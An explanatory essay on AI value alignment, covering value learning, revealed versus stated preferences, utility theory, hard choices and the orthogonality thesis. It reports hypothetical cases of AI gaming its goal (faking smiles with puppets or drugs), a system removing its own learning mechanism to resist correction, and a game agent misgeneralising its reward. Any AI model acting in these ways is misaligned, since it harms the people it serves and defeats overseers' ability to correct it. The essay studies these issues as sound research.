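# Whether an artificial general intelligence can relate to human values, and how those values could be found out

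## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Value alignment is research on getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to act on human values. The task grows with the range of things a system does. A chess program doesn't need to be told what matters in life, but a program that runs a household's money or a hospital's waiting list makes choices that affect people's health and freedom. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work humans can do, across fields, so it would make such choices all the time.

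Anyone who wants an AGI to act on human values assumes that a machine can have some real relation to a value, and that humans can find out what their values are. The relation might be no more than correctly predicting which of two outcomes people will call better, or it might go as far as the machine itself having something at stake. Humans would need to know their values well enough to pass them on, or to recognise them if a machine worked them out.

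A machine could completely satisfy the first assumption without satisfying the second. Ana, an invented person, watches a video feed on her phone past midnight on 8 evenings out of 10, and she says that she values her sleep. Suppose an assistant on the phone can act flawlessly on any value once it has the right one. It should lock the feed at midnight if Ana values sleep more. But if the feed is worth more to her than the lost hour, and her remark about sleep is just the sort of thing people say, the lock takes away something she cares about. Making the assistant more skilful or more obedient does not help, because it lacks a fact about Ana, or perhaps a decision about what to count as such a fact.

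*What is ambitious value learning?* distinguishes between defining the behaviour that people would want from an AI system and computing that behaviour. For the first task, it allows unlimited computing power and any number of questions to a human, but somebody still has to supply the definition. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that the usual description of alignment, "act in accordance with human intentions or values", leaves open which values, and whose. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, note that writers often rely on an intuitive sense of "human values". They also doubt that human preferences are the right target, since some humans are sadists.

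### The terms

Discussions of AGI often confuse how general a system is with how well it performs. Musser distinguishes the two in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, where a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The industry openly aims to build AGI, and Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called it his laboratory's guiding ambition in an interview that Mathur (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*.

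People in the field disagree about whether the strongest systems of late 2026 already count as AGI. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports Musk's claim that even superintelligence has arrived and the researcher Yann LeCun's mocking reply of 22 November. It adds that neither AGI nor superintelligence has an agreed threshold. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from the newsletter One Useful Thing, uses a definition limited to work at a computer and rates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI.

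A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict text. After this stage, a network given the words "she put the kettle on the" assigns a high probability to "stove" and a tiny one to "moon". Developers then train it further to answer as they want.

Much of the later stage is training on human feedback. People read two answers to the same request, such as a request for advice on falling asleep, and pick the better one. A second network learns to score each answer so that the scores predict the picks. In the common version, the predicted chance that a person picks answer A over answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73 per cent, and if the scores are equal, it is 50 per cent. The developers then adjust the LLM so that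 its answers score higher. At best, the score measures which answers these people picked under these conditions. Whether it also measures anyone's values is a separate question.

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, without the reason for it. At half past midnight, Ana ranks another video above going to bed. Economists call a preference "revealed" if they infer it from a choice and "stated" if the person reports it when asked. Ana's evenings and her remark about sleep seem to give opposite rankings.

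A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the numbers reproduce a consistent set of preferences. If Ana ranked sleeping above reading and reading above the feed, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 would fit. So would 300, 2 and 1, because only the order matters when outcomes are certain. When chance is involved, the distances between the numbers matter too. Suppose Ana can choose either an evening of reading or a coin toss between sleep and the feed. With 3, 2 and 1, the toss has an average utility of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as reading, so she should be indifferent. With 300, 2 and 1, the average is 150.5, so she should take the toss. The preferences must be consistent because no numbers can fit a circular ranking. If Ana ranked sleep above reading, reading above the feed and the feed above sleep, the number for sleep would have to be larger than itself.

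A reward function is a rule that gives each state or action a number, and in the model, the agent tries to get the highest total it can. The program that chooses Ana's videos might get one point for each minute she watches. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation. The program's policy might include showing comedy clips after midnight and switching to music after two skipped clips. In reinforcement learning, a program changes its policy by trial and error to increase its total reward. Ana's video program could score very well while she loses sleep, because its reward function doesn't include sleep. Researchers use the same terms for humans, and treat Ana as though she too were collecting points by some rule that they want to discover.

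### From writing values down to learning them

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, uses several attempts to show how the obvious plan of writing the right reward function or utility function by hand fails. One was Bill Hibbard's 2001 suggestion to train a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and posture, and then build a more intelligent system that would act to maximise the happiness recognised. Soares replies that the more intelligent system would score highest by manufacturing enormous numbers of puppets that set off the recogniser. Hibbard later accepted that his proposal was flawed.

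If puppets are forbidden, the system has reason to look for the nearest permitted way to reach the same high count of smiles, such as drugging people or, if drugs are banned too, stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains directly. Each ban rules out one method, but the system still maximises the count. The goal does not include the size or moral worth of whatever is smiling, so the system is free to push either to any extreme that raises the count.

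Most proposals for less direct ways of getting human values into an AGI date from 2004 to 2010, according to the encyclopedia entry *value learning* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place. One of them, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, would have the machine act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Value learning in the present sense, where a machine infers what humans value from evidence instead of being given a fixed list, goes back to *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011). Daniel Dewey objected to reinforcement learning for AGI because it can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Humans have different goals, he argued, so such agents would often act against them.

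His alternative is an agent that does not know its utility function at the start. It gives each of many candidate functions a probability based on the evidence, then picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose there are only two candidates in Ana's case. One gives 1 to a night's sleep and 0 to a night with the feed, and the other reverses the numbers. If the agent gives the sleep candidate a probability of p, locking the feed is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and leaving it on is worth 1 − p. The agent therefore locks the feed if p is above one half.

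This design moves the whole difficulty into p. Dewey acknowledges this, writing that his agents can learn any utility function provided that we give them an idea of what constitutes evidence about it. Ana's eight late evenings lower p if the designers count what people do as evidence, while her remark raises it if they count what people say. The agent cannot choose between these rules by watching Ana for longer, since it needs a rule before it can learn anything about her values from her evenings.

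Soares defends the indirect approach by comparing it with image recognition. Nobody can write down a formal test for whether a video contains a cat, but programmers can train a system to recognise cats from examples. Recognising values is not enough, though. Humans understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, but they have not concluded that contraceptives are abhorrent. Similarly, a machine might understand perfectly what its makers intended and have no inclination to do it. The more general claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently is called the orthogonality thesis. Soares therefore wants a system that learns what people value and is also motivated by what it has learned. He also worries that the operators have poor introspective access to their own goals.

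Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, also starts from the danger of mistakes in hand-coded values, and compares learning values to the way children acquire theirs. He then discusses a problem that arises in learning values but not in learning facts. The learner already has some values, and these can give it a reason to influence what it is taught next. In an example from Soares's report, a system currently rates happy-looking puppets highly, predicts that more training data will lower that rating, and can remove its own learning mechanism. By its current ratings, removing the mechanism looks like a good move. Armstrong proposes an agent designed to be indifferent to which values it ends up with, and shows that the problem does not arise for it.

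Researchers now commonly divide alignment into a technical part, about how to make a system act reliably on given values, and a normative part, about which values those should be and who decides. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) finds that research has focused more on the technical part, and warns that the division hides how much the parts affect each other. For instance, a program that maximises a running total fits a morality of producing the most good more easily than a morality of rights that no total may override. The division also has no obvious place for the question about Ana. Before anyone can decide whether a machine should serve her values, someone has to find out what they are, which is partly a matter of evidence.

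### Why observation may not be enough

David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how the second could follow from the first. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap. For example, the fact that Ana watches the feed past midnight on 8 evenings out of 10 does not imply that the assistant ought to leave the feed on. The argument needs another premise, such as that an assistant ought to give people what they choose. If the premise is instead that an assistant ought to help people do what they say they value, the same ten evenings, together with her remark, support locking the feed.

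The is-ought gap threatens any plan to observe values because everything a person or a machine could observe, including choices, answers to questions and brain scans, falls on the "is" side. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* describes the puzzle for the learner, which is that an agent could pursue any values regardless of what the world outside it is like, so it is unclear where evidence about values would come from. The post also observes that people talk naturally of having beliefs about their own values, and takes this as strong evidence that something in the head works like such beliefs. This is suggestive, but people also talk naturally of luck, so talking naturally about something doesn't show that it exists.

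"Ana values her sleep" may be a plain fact about her psychology. If so, inferring it from what she does and says goes from one "is" to another, much as a doctor infers an infection from a fever, and Hume's point is no obstacle. How fully this answers the worry depends on what a value is, and philosophers and economists have rival accounts of that. An "ought" is also still involved in two places. Calling the eight evenings lapses applies a standard of how Ana should choose, which a bare record of her evenings does not contain. And even a complete and correct description of what Ana values would not establish that a machine ought to serve it, as the case of the sadist shows. Observation is therefore still useful, but it needs assumptions that someone must state and defend. This applies to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, as much as to simply asking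 people.

Another response is to give up looking for a final premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that the American philosopher John Dewey (not the Dewey of value learning) replaced the search for a supreme ethical principle with the search for a method of improving our value judgements. On that view, Ana could try out "sleep matters more" and revise it, though she would still have to judge whether the trial had gone well.

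To answer the whole question, a researcher would first have to decide what counts as a human value, and then what relation a machine must have to it. The next step would be to gather evidence from what people do and say, what they learn by living with their choices, and the reasons they give. The researcher would have to correct that evidence for error, change over time and disagreement between people, and then express the result in concepts that the machine shares. The researcher could test whether the machine had adopted the value only after completing these steps.

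## Choosing what to count as a human value

Ana's assistant needs a rule about what counts as evidence of her values, and nobody can write that rule without some view of what a value is. The eight late evenings settle what she values if her values are just a pattern in what she does, but they are fallible evidence if her values are something in her head that her choices express badly. Turchin and Denkenberger found both views in *Literature Review*, which compares what 22 writers on AI safety had proposed up to the start of 2019. They call a theory behaviourist if it places values only in behaviour, such as choice or approval, and internalist if it treats values as existing inside the brain whether or not anyone extracts them. Some theories reduce human values to two drives, survival and reproduction, while others describe them as a matrix of associations between all of a person's concepts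 and rewards.

### Five accounts of value

An assistant that took Ana's revealed preferences to be her values would receive a log of what she chose and, ideally, what else she could have chosen. Her phone already produces such a log, so the assistant can react at once without interviewing her. Choosing also requires her to give something up, which a remark about sleep does not. But someone who can't stop watching leaves much the same log as someone who loves watching. The log also contains nothing about situations Ana has never been in, such as a medical emergency, where a wrong guess could do great harm. And preferences adapt to what people can get, a point *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) takes from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. For example, someone who has never had a quiet bedroom may have stopped looking for one.

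Stated preferences cover more situations, because a questioner can ask about an emergency that hasn't happened. The data are answers, such as Ana's reply when someone asks whether she would give up an hour of videos for an hour of sleep, or a person's pick between two chatbot replies. Ana's answer may depend on when she gives it, and it leaves out her reason. The picks used in chatbot training may not be preferences in the ordinary sense. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the people who make them usually judge how well a reply meets some standard, such as following the instructions or avoiding harm. Someone who picks the more harmless reply may not want either reply for herself.

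The psychologist Shalom Schwartz focuses on broad motivational goals, such as security, achievement and benevolence. In his theory, as *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, values are beliefs, closely linked to emotions, that inform which actions people select. He holds that people in every culture share the same basic values, that an adult's values stay fairly fixed, and that when two values conflict, the one more important to the person guides the choice.

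A machine would receive a short profile for each person, perhaps a dozen numbers from a questionnaire. The profile allows comparison between people and is relevant to choices the questionnaire didn't cover. But it doesn't specify which acts serve a goal. Even if Ana scored high on security, her profile wouldn't show whether losing an hour of sleep would threaten her security. Smart and colleagues object that the theory is too individualistic, and they class it as ultimately monistic (recognising only one basic value) because a hierarchy resolves every conflict. That label seems wrong, since a person who ranks benevolence above achievement still has two values and can regret what she gave up.

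Another account identifies a person's values with the principles or reasons on which they act. The machine would receive explanations, for example that Ana teaches at eight and is short with the children when she is tired. It could then infer that Saturday night is different, which it could not infer from a ranking of sleep above videos alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count desires, judgements (that a film is artistic enough to be worth watching) and acts of will (the intention to pursue a career) among a person's reasons. An obvious problem is that people invent reasons after they act. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a reason can justify an action even if it did not cause it. That answer is fair if the aim is to learn which reasons Ana would stand by, but it helps less if the aim is to predict what she will do.

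Developers already write principles for their systems. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) groups Anthropic's constitutional method and OpenAI's Model Spec as "values as text", and objects that unstructured text doesn't commit to any account of what human values are. A document that instructs a chatbot to be honest and kind may not specify what to do when the honest answer is unkind. Researchers have also tried to give people's reasons more structure, for example by collecting them in a "moral graph".

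The last account concerns thick values. Philosophers call a concept thin if it only evaluates, as "better" does, and thick if it both describes and evaluates, as "health", "humour" and "beauty" do. Many thick ideals make sense only within a way of life. Suppose the videos are clips that Ana's brother sends from abroad, and they keep each other company by watching them the same night. The log records this as screen time. To recognise it as keeping company, a machine would need stories, descriptions of the family's habits, and examples of what people who share those habits call "keeping company" and what they refuse to call that.

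Such material captures what Ana cares about in terms she would recognise, and LLMs have been trained on a great deal of it. But it yields no obvious number, and an outsider can hardly check it. The literature also uses "thick" in more than one sense. Smart and colleagues follow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, for whom a thick description includes the purpose and social setting of an act. *Full-Stack Alignment* also requires a theory of how values are structured, so a long, vivid story about Ana could be thick in Geertz's sense but not in that paper's.

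### When preferences fit a utility function

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever she finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C. For a finite list of options with certain outcomes, these two conditions are enough to build a utility function. Each option's utility can be the number of options on the list that it is at least as good as, including itself. For Ana's sleep, reading and feed, this gives 3, 2 and 1, as before. Completeness ensures that every pair of options can be compared, and transitivity ensures that a better option always gets a higher number.

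When outcomes are uncertain, the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern adds two conditions. Continuity means that preferences vary smoothly with probabilities. Independence means that mixing the same chance of some third outcome into both options does not change which one a person prefers. If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, she chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function.

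Critics attack the completeness condition most. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, or move to one with material security but no political freedom. Suppose she cannot say that either is better. If the options were equal, each might get a utility of 5. A slightly higher salary abroad, worth 0.1, would then raise the utility of moving to 5.1 and make it the better option. If the raise leaves her just as torn, the options were not equal, and giving each option a single number cannot capture her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite empirical work in which people have incomplete preferences. A defender of utility functions could reply that she has a ranking but doesn't know it yet. An observer would see the same hesitation in either case.

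One way to represent a gap is to give each option a range instead of a number, and to count an option as better only if its whole range lies above the other's. Staying might get 3 to 8 and moving 4 to 7. The raise shifts moving to 4.1 to 7.1, but the ranges still overlap, so the gap remains.

People can rank two experiences even without a common unit for measuring them. A column in the New Statesman (2021) argues that there is no common scale for the pleasure of playing with a puppy and the joy of holding one's newborn child. Even if that is right, plenty of parents would say without hesitation which matters more to them.

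The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that some options are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Examples in her *Human in the Loop!* include becoming a physician or an architect, and living in the city or the country. Each option is better in some respects, and overall the two are in the same neighbourhood of value. Chang calls such options "on a par" and the choice between them hard. She distinguishes parity from uncertainty and from incomparability because they permit different conduct. If two options are truly incomparable, the relation between them doesn't rule out tossing a coin. In a hard choice, she says, that relation never makes a coin toss permissible, so a machine that picks at random has made a mistake.

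Her remedy is to build machines that recognise hard choices and involve people in making them. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a project she leads to develop such tools. In recruitment, for example, the system would flag two differently qualified candidates as a hard choice, and the hiring committee would say which values matter most. The committee's answer would also shape later decisions. The project lasts one year and uses simplified models, so it can show at most that the idea works on a small scale.

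Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options, and that keeping a human involved is not a sufficient safeguard in many settings. If Wang is right, the committee never hears about the candidates it should have discussed, unless designers change how the machine compares options.

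In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang says that people resolve a hard choice by committing to an option, and that forcing a ranking distorts their values. If Ana's choice between two careers is hard in this sense, there may be no ranking for her assistant to discover until she commits to a career, however much data it has.

### What alignment researchers assume

Smart and colleagues wanted to know which theory of value alignment researchers rely on, whether or not they state it. They began with four highly cited papers from 2017 to 2022, three of them about learning from human feedback. They then used the search service Semantic Scholar to collect 576 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 that cited those four, and sorted them by citation count. They discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing and kept 94, partly because of the time needed to read them.

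Five of the co-authors did the annotation, two for each paper, with a rubric of 13 questions. Most concern the paper's picture of values:

- Does it define or describe value?
- Does it assume one basic value or several?
- Are values measurable?
- Are they revealed preferences or prescribed principles?
- Is the approach abstract or concrete?
- Do values come from individuals or from groups?
- Are they static or dynamic, and does the paper describe them thinly or thickly?

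The remaining questions are whether values can emerge in an AI system on their own, whether AI should follow human values, which humans' values the research concerns, how many human raters took part, and whether the method maximises utility. The annotators could answer each question in one of two ways or mark it "not applicable". They added the question about definitions after a first reading, when they noticed how few papers gave a definition.

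| What the paper does | Share of the 94 papers | Agreement between annotators | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names no particular group whose values count | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Lets preferences stand for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Describes values thinly | 66% | 53% | 0.24 |
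| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

Only 9 per cent of the papers took principles as the basis of values, and 3 per cent gave thick descriptions.

Kappa corrects agreement for chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters when most answers are the same. Two annotators who each marked 90 per cent of papers "measurable" at random would still agree on 82 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The results on measurability and preferences are the most reliable. The result on missing definitions is less reliable than it looks, and the figures for thin and static values hardly count as findings, because agreement on them was near one half. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85 per cent, but the 15 rows of their agreement table average about 70. Their figures on rater pools are also inconsistent. They write that 29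 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters, but also that 77 per cent of the papers with human raters did not. Even if all 94 had used human raters, the second figure could not exceed 69 per cent.

The sample is skewed towards preferences because papers that cite the founding work on human feedback are more likely than others to use that method, which involves maximising a learned score, as Smart and colleagues acknowledge. The 22 writers in Turchin and Denkenberger's survey offered many explicit theories of value, so such theories may be more neglected in the engineering literature than in the field as a whole. The sample also includes no papers after 2024. IEAI (2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, still describes most widely deployed systems as equating human preferences with human values, but it relies on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues for this claim and provides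 no new count.

Smart and colleagues call their paper a critical intervention and took the critique by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues as one of their starting points. Their critical stance need not invalidate their counts, but one of their conclusions goes too far. They argue that anyone who trains models on preferences is committed to believing that values are individual, static and reducible to one scale. An engineer can use people's choices as rough data without believing any of this. In one of the four founding papers, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI state explicitly that their method aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values.

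### The case against preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against four connected claims, which they call "preferentist". The first is that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. The second is that rational agents, including AI systems, should maximise expected utility. The third is that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences. The fourth is that an AI system serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate.

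Part of the attack concerns what the mathematics can express. A standard reward function adds up points for each state and action, so past events affect the points only if the state records them. Suppose Ana promises her brother on Monday to watch his clip on Thursday. If Thursday's state contains only the time, the clip and her tiredness, watching earns the same points whether or not she promised. A designer can add the promise to the state, but has to think of it first. Utility functions over whole histories avoid this problem, but they are so flexible that any behaviour fits at least one of them. For example, a function can give 1 point to exactly what Ana did and 0 to everything else.

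A second difficulty is that a preference doesn't include the reason behind it, and without the reason nobody can tell how it should extend to a new case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct preferences from values in a process they call evaluate, commensurate, decide. In Ana's case, one evaluation might rank her options by how rested she will be and another by how well she keeps her brother company. She then weighs the two, perhaps differently on a school night, and acts on the result. A machine that records only her choices can't identify which part changed when she chooses differently. The AI safety researcher Kaj Sotala, whose objections Turchin and Denkenberger report, also argues that a utility function ignores what the person experiences and handles inner conflict badly. Ana would have such a conflict if she wanted the feed but wished she didn't.

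Preferences can be perfectly consistent and still be bad. Expected utility theory describes how people can get what they prefer, and a sadist can satisfy all of its conditions. The theory also doesn't determine which preferences count when they change. If months of watching have given Ana a stronger taste for the feed, an assistant that serves her present preferences is serving a taste that the feed itself strengthened. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that in such cases the later preferences need not be better informed than the earlier ones, so the assistant needs another standard to choose between them.

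### The defence of preferences

Preferences are an adequate guide to what people value in many tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept that people who buy groceries, plan a trip or check their mathematics homework are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. A single score can then reasonably summarize what they want, and a system confined to the task can do only limited damage if the score is somewhat wrong.

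A defender can also deny that utility functions have to be thin. A designer could define one over features such as "rested" and "kept her brother company", with a weight for each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that there is much to say for this. They reply that the weights still force every value onto one scale, and that judging whether an act is helpful takes more than reading off a feature, because it requires working out the other person's goal and whether the act served it. They seem right that this judgment is difficult, but a sufficiently capable model could make it and pass the result to the utility function. Their reply therefore has to rely more on the objection to a single scale.

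The traditional argument for putting everything on one scale is that people who don't can end up with a sure loss. Someone with circular preferences would pay a penny for each swap around the circle and end up with what she had at the start, minus the pennies. Johan Gustafsson has extended this "money pump" argument to incomplete preferences. The would-be emigrant, for example, might now be about to move with the raise. She has no preference between that and staying, so she may swap it for staying. She also has no preference between staying and moving without the raise, so she may swap again and end up moving without it.

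Elliott Thornley answers that she can refuse any option worse than one she has already turned down. She then declines the last swap and keeps her gap without loss. But her choice now depends on her history, since the same swap would be acceptable to someone who never had the raise. Gustafsson's principles of rationality exclude such dependence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this counts against the principles, and in ordinary life it is not strange for people to consider what they have already given up.

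For systems that serve many people, defenders cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose every person and the machine satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and agree on probabilities, and the machine prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the machine's utility function must be a weighted sum of the people's utility functions. Agreeing with a unanimous public seems a modest requirement, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions also require each person's preferences to be complete, which is the point in dispute. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights.

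Relying on preferences also offers some protection against designers who think they know better. If the assistant may overrule Ana's choices for the sake of her real values, someone has to decide what those values are, and it may be the company that sells the phone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, and they treat people's expressed preferences as information about what those people care about. Both sides therefore want evidence from preferences. The critique is strong against treating preferences as the values themselves, at least outside narrow tasks, but much weaker against learning from them.

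### From an account of value to a target

A further choice is what a machine should aim at. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. If Ana tells an assistant to wake her at seven every day, one that follows instructions literally would wake her on holidays too, while one that follows her intentions would let her sleep. If she is still watching her video feed at midnight, an assistant that serves her revealed preferences would leave it on. One that serves her informed preferences would do what she would want if she were rational and knew how tired she would be, which could mean locking the feed. One that serves her interests might lock it even if she knew this and still wanted to watch.

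Gabriel favours values in a moral sense. On his definition, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues quote, the agent does what is morally right, as defined by a person or a society. Such an assistant could refuse to help Ana send a cruel message, however much she wanted to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find this idea hard to put into practice and propose a narrower target, the standards that suit the system's role. On their view, a good assistant is unsure what the person wants, admits that some choices are hard, allows for her values to change, and takes other people into account. It would probably tell Ana that it is past midnight and let her decide about the lock.

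## Whether intelligence by itself leads to human values

Choosing a target for Ana's assistant would matter much less if a sufficiently intelligent machine developed good values by itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known reason to doubt that it would in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could be very skilled at these and have counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or making as many paperclips as possible, as its only final goal.

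The "almost" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

### Three claims under one name

People use the name "orthogonality" for at least three claims. The possibility claim, which is Bostrom's, is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. The independence claim is that intelligence has no tendency to bring good goals, so a system's intelligence is no evidence of what its goals are. The forecast is that training will in fact produce goals unlike ours. The possibility claim doesn't imply the independence claim, still less the forecast. For example, a few doctors have been poisoners, but it doesn't follow that doctors are no more inclined to heal than anyone else, or that the next doctor will poison her patients.

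*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the possibility claim and then talk as if they had established the others. Its author polled readers on what the thesis implies. In the first version of the poll, 14 of 16 answered that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the author admits that the wording and an early comment may have swayed people, but readers don't agree on what the thesis is.

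### What the arguments for possibility establish

Hume also thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. This is separate from the is-ought gap, which concerns whether conclusions about what ought to be done follow from facts alone. Suppose a program believes that Ana will be exhausted tomorrow. If its goal is for her to be rested, the belief gives it a reason to lock the feed, but if its goal is viewing time, the same belief might lead it to pick shorter and brighter clips that a tired person can still follow. If Hume is right, a machine could acquire any number of true beliefs and keep its original goal.

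Bostrom doesn't want his thesis to depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate action. Even if some can, he argues, a strong enough standing desire could outweigh them, or a very intelligent system might never acquire them. The system might also be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires. His thesis is only about what is possible, so any one of these possibilities is enough to support it.

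In *General purpose intelligence* (2013), Armstrong notes that if a program has an explicit utility function, a programmer can replace the function without changing the planning. For example, a planner that assigns utilities of 3, 2 and 1 to Ana's sleep, reading and feed gets her to bed. If a programmer changes the utilities to 1, 2 and 3, the same planner keeps her up just as skilfully.

Many systems, including neural networks and people, have no separate utility function to replace, so Armstrong offers another argument for them. Imagine an "oracle", a superintelligent system that only answers questions accurately. Someone could connect it to a simpler program with any goal, which would use the oracle to predict the result of each available action and then take the one that best served its goal. The company behind Ana's feed could ask the oracle which clip would keep her watching longest,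 and have a second program play that clip. The combined system would understand Ana very well and act to increase her viewing time. Anyone who denies that such systems are possible has to say that only machines with certain goals can predict accurately, and that a whole society, strongly motivated and given a million years, would fail to build an efficient machine with a goal outside that set, which is hard to believe.

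The orthogonality thesis does not show that a new system will almost certainly have goals incompatible with human life. A common argument for that forecast is that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible, but developers who want a helpful assistant don't choose its goal at random. Typists rarely produce gibberish, even though most possible strings of letters are gibberish. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that if human-compatible motives are not much harder to produce than others, most developers will produce them, because most want to. Armstrong says that for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets it in the same modest way.

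Support for the forecast has to come from how training works. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the known failures fall far short of what the catastrophic predictions require. In one of them, an agent trained on a game with keys and chests learned to collect keys for their own sake and neglected the chests. The paper adds that any current language model could explain why this is a mistake, though people dispute what an LLM's grasp of values proves. The paper covers examples known by June 2026, many of them from very simple systems. An agent that can only move around a small game could not have revealed a more dangerous goal, so its harmless failure is weak evidence about what a capable system would do.

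The evidence on the independence claim is mixed. Armstrong lists famous scientists whose morals ranged from the humanitarian (Darwin) to the murderous (Ted Kaczynski). Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, defends the view that a superintelligence could have bad goals, but also reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, which suggests a connection between intelligence and morality. Neither example compares scientists with other people of their time, which would be needed to show a tendency. All of these scientists also had human brains and upbringings, which a machine lacks.

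*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) observes that language models have become much more capable in three years, while sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unsafe use of tools persist. This is evidence against the claim that intelligence guarantees human values, but not against the claim that it tends to lead to them, because a fault can persist while becoming rarer. Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) cites research suggesting that language models that reason better also reason better about morality. This doesn't establish that they act better, since a person can reason well about ethics and still act badly.

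### If there are moral truths

Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a machine might discover moral facts as it might discover a theorem. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), there is "a decent chance, and not certainty" that humans and AI would in that case agree on moral values.

Häggström (2021) explains in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that intelligence by itself would lead an agent to act morally only if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them moves it to act on them. Philosophers call the last condition internalism, and Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He imagines a machine with the sole goal of winning at the board game Go that works out that killing everyone would break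 the Ten Commandments. It could accept this as a fact and go ahead anyway, because the commandments have no bearing on its goal. Even if they were the objectively true morality, the machine could still disregard them unless internalism also held.

Bostrom replies to the realist that instrumental skill may not include whatever a full grasp of moral truth requires. He borrows a character from Derek Parfit who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants. *The domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they rule out a large part of Bostrom's supposed range of possible minds. That is right if great intelligence brings a full grasp of those truths, but Bostrom denies that it does.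 His denial is easier to accept for a system that only plans than for an AGI, which could presumably do moral philosophy at least as well as most philosophers.

Internalism may also be too weak to support the realist's case. Dung argues that this case misunderstands what internalism implies. More cautious forms of internalism hold that a moral judgement brings some motivation, which other desires can outweigh. Someone who judges that she ought to visit a sick aunt may feel some motivation to go and still stay at home. Similarly, a machine with a weak moral motivation would still make paperclips if its desire to make them were stronger.

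The true morality would also have to be good for humans, which *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) includes in its own list of premises. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* in which pleasure is the only good, so a moral machine would have reason to convert all matter, including people, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

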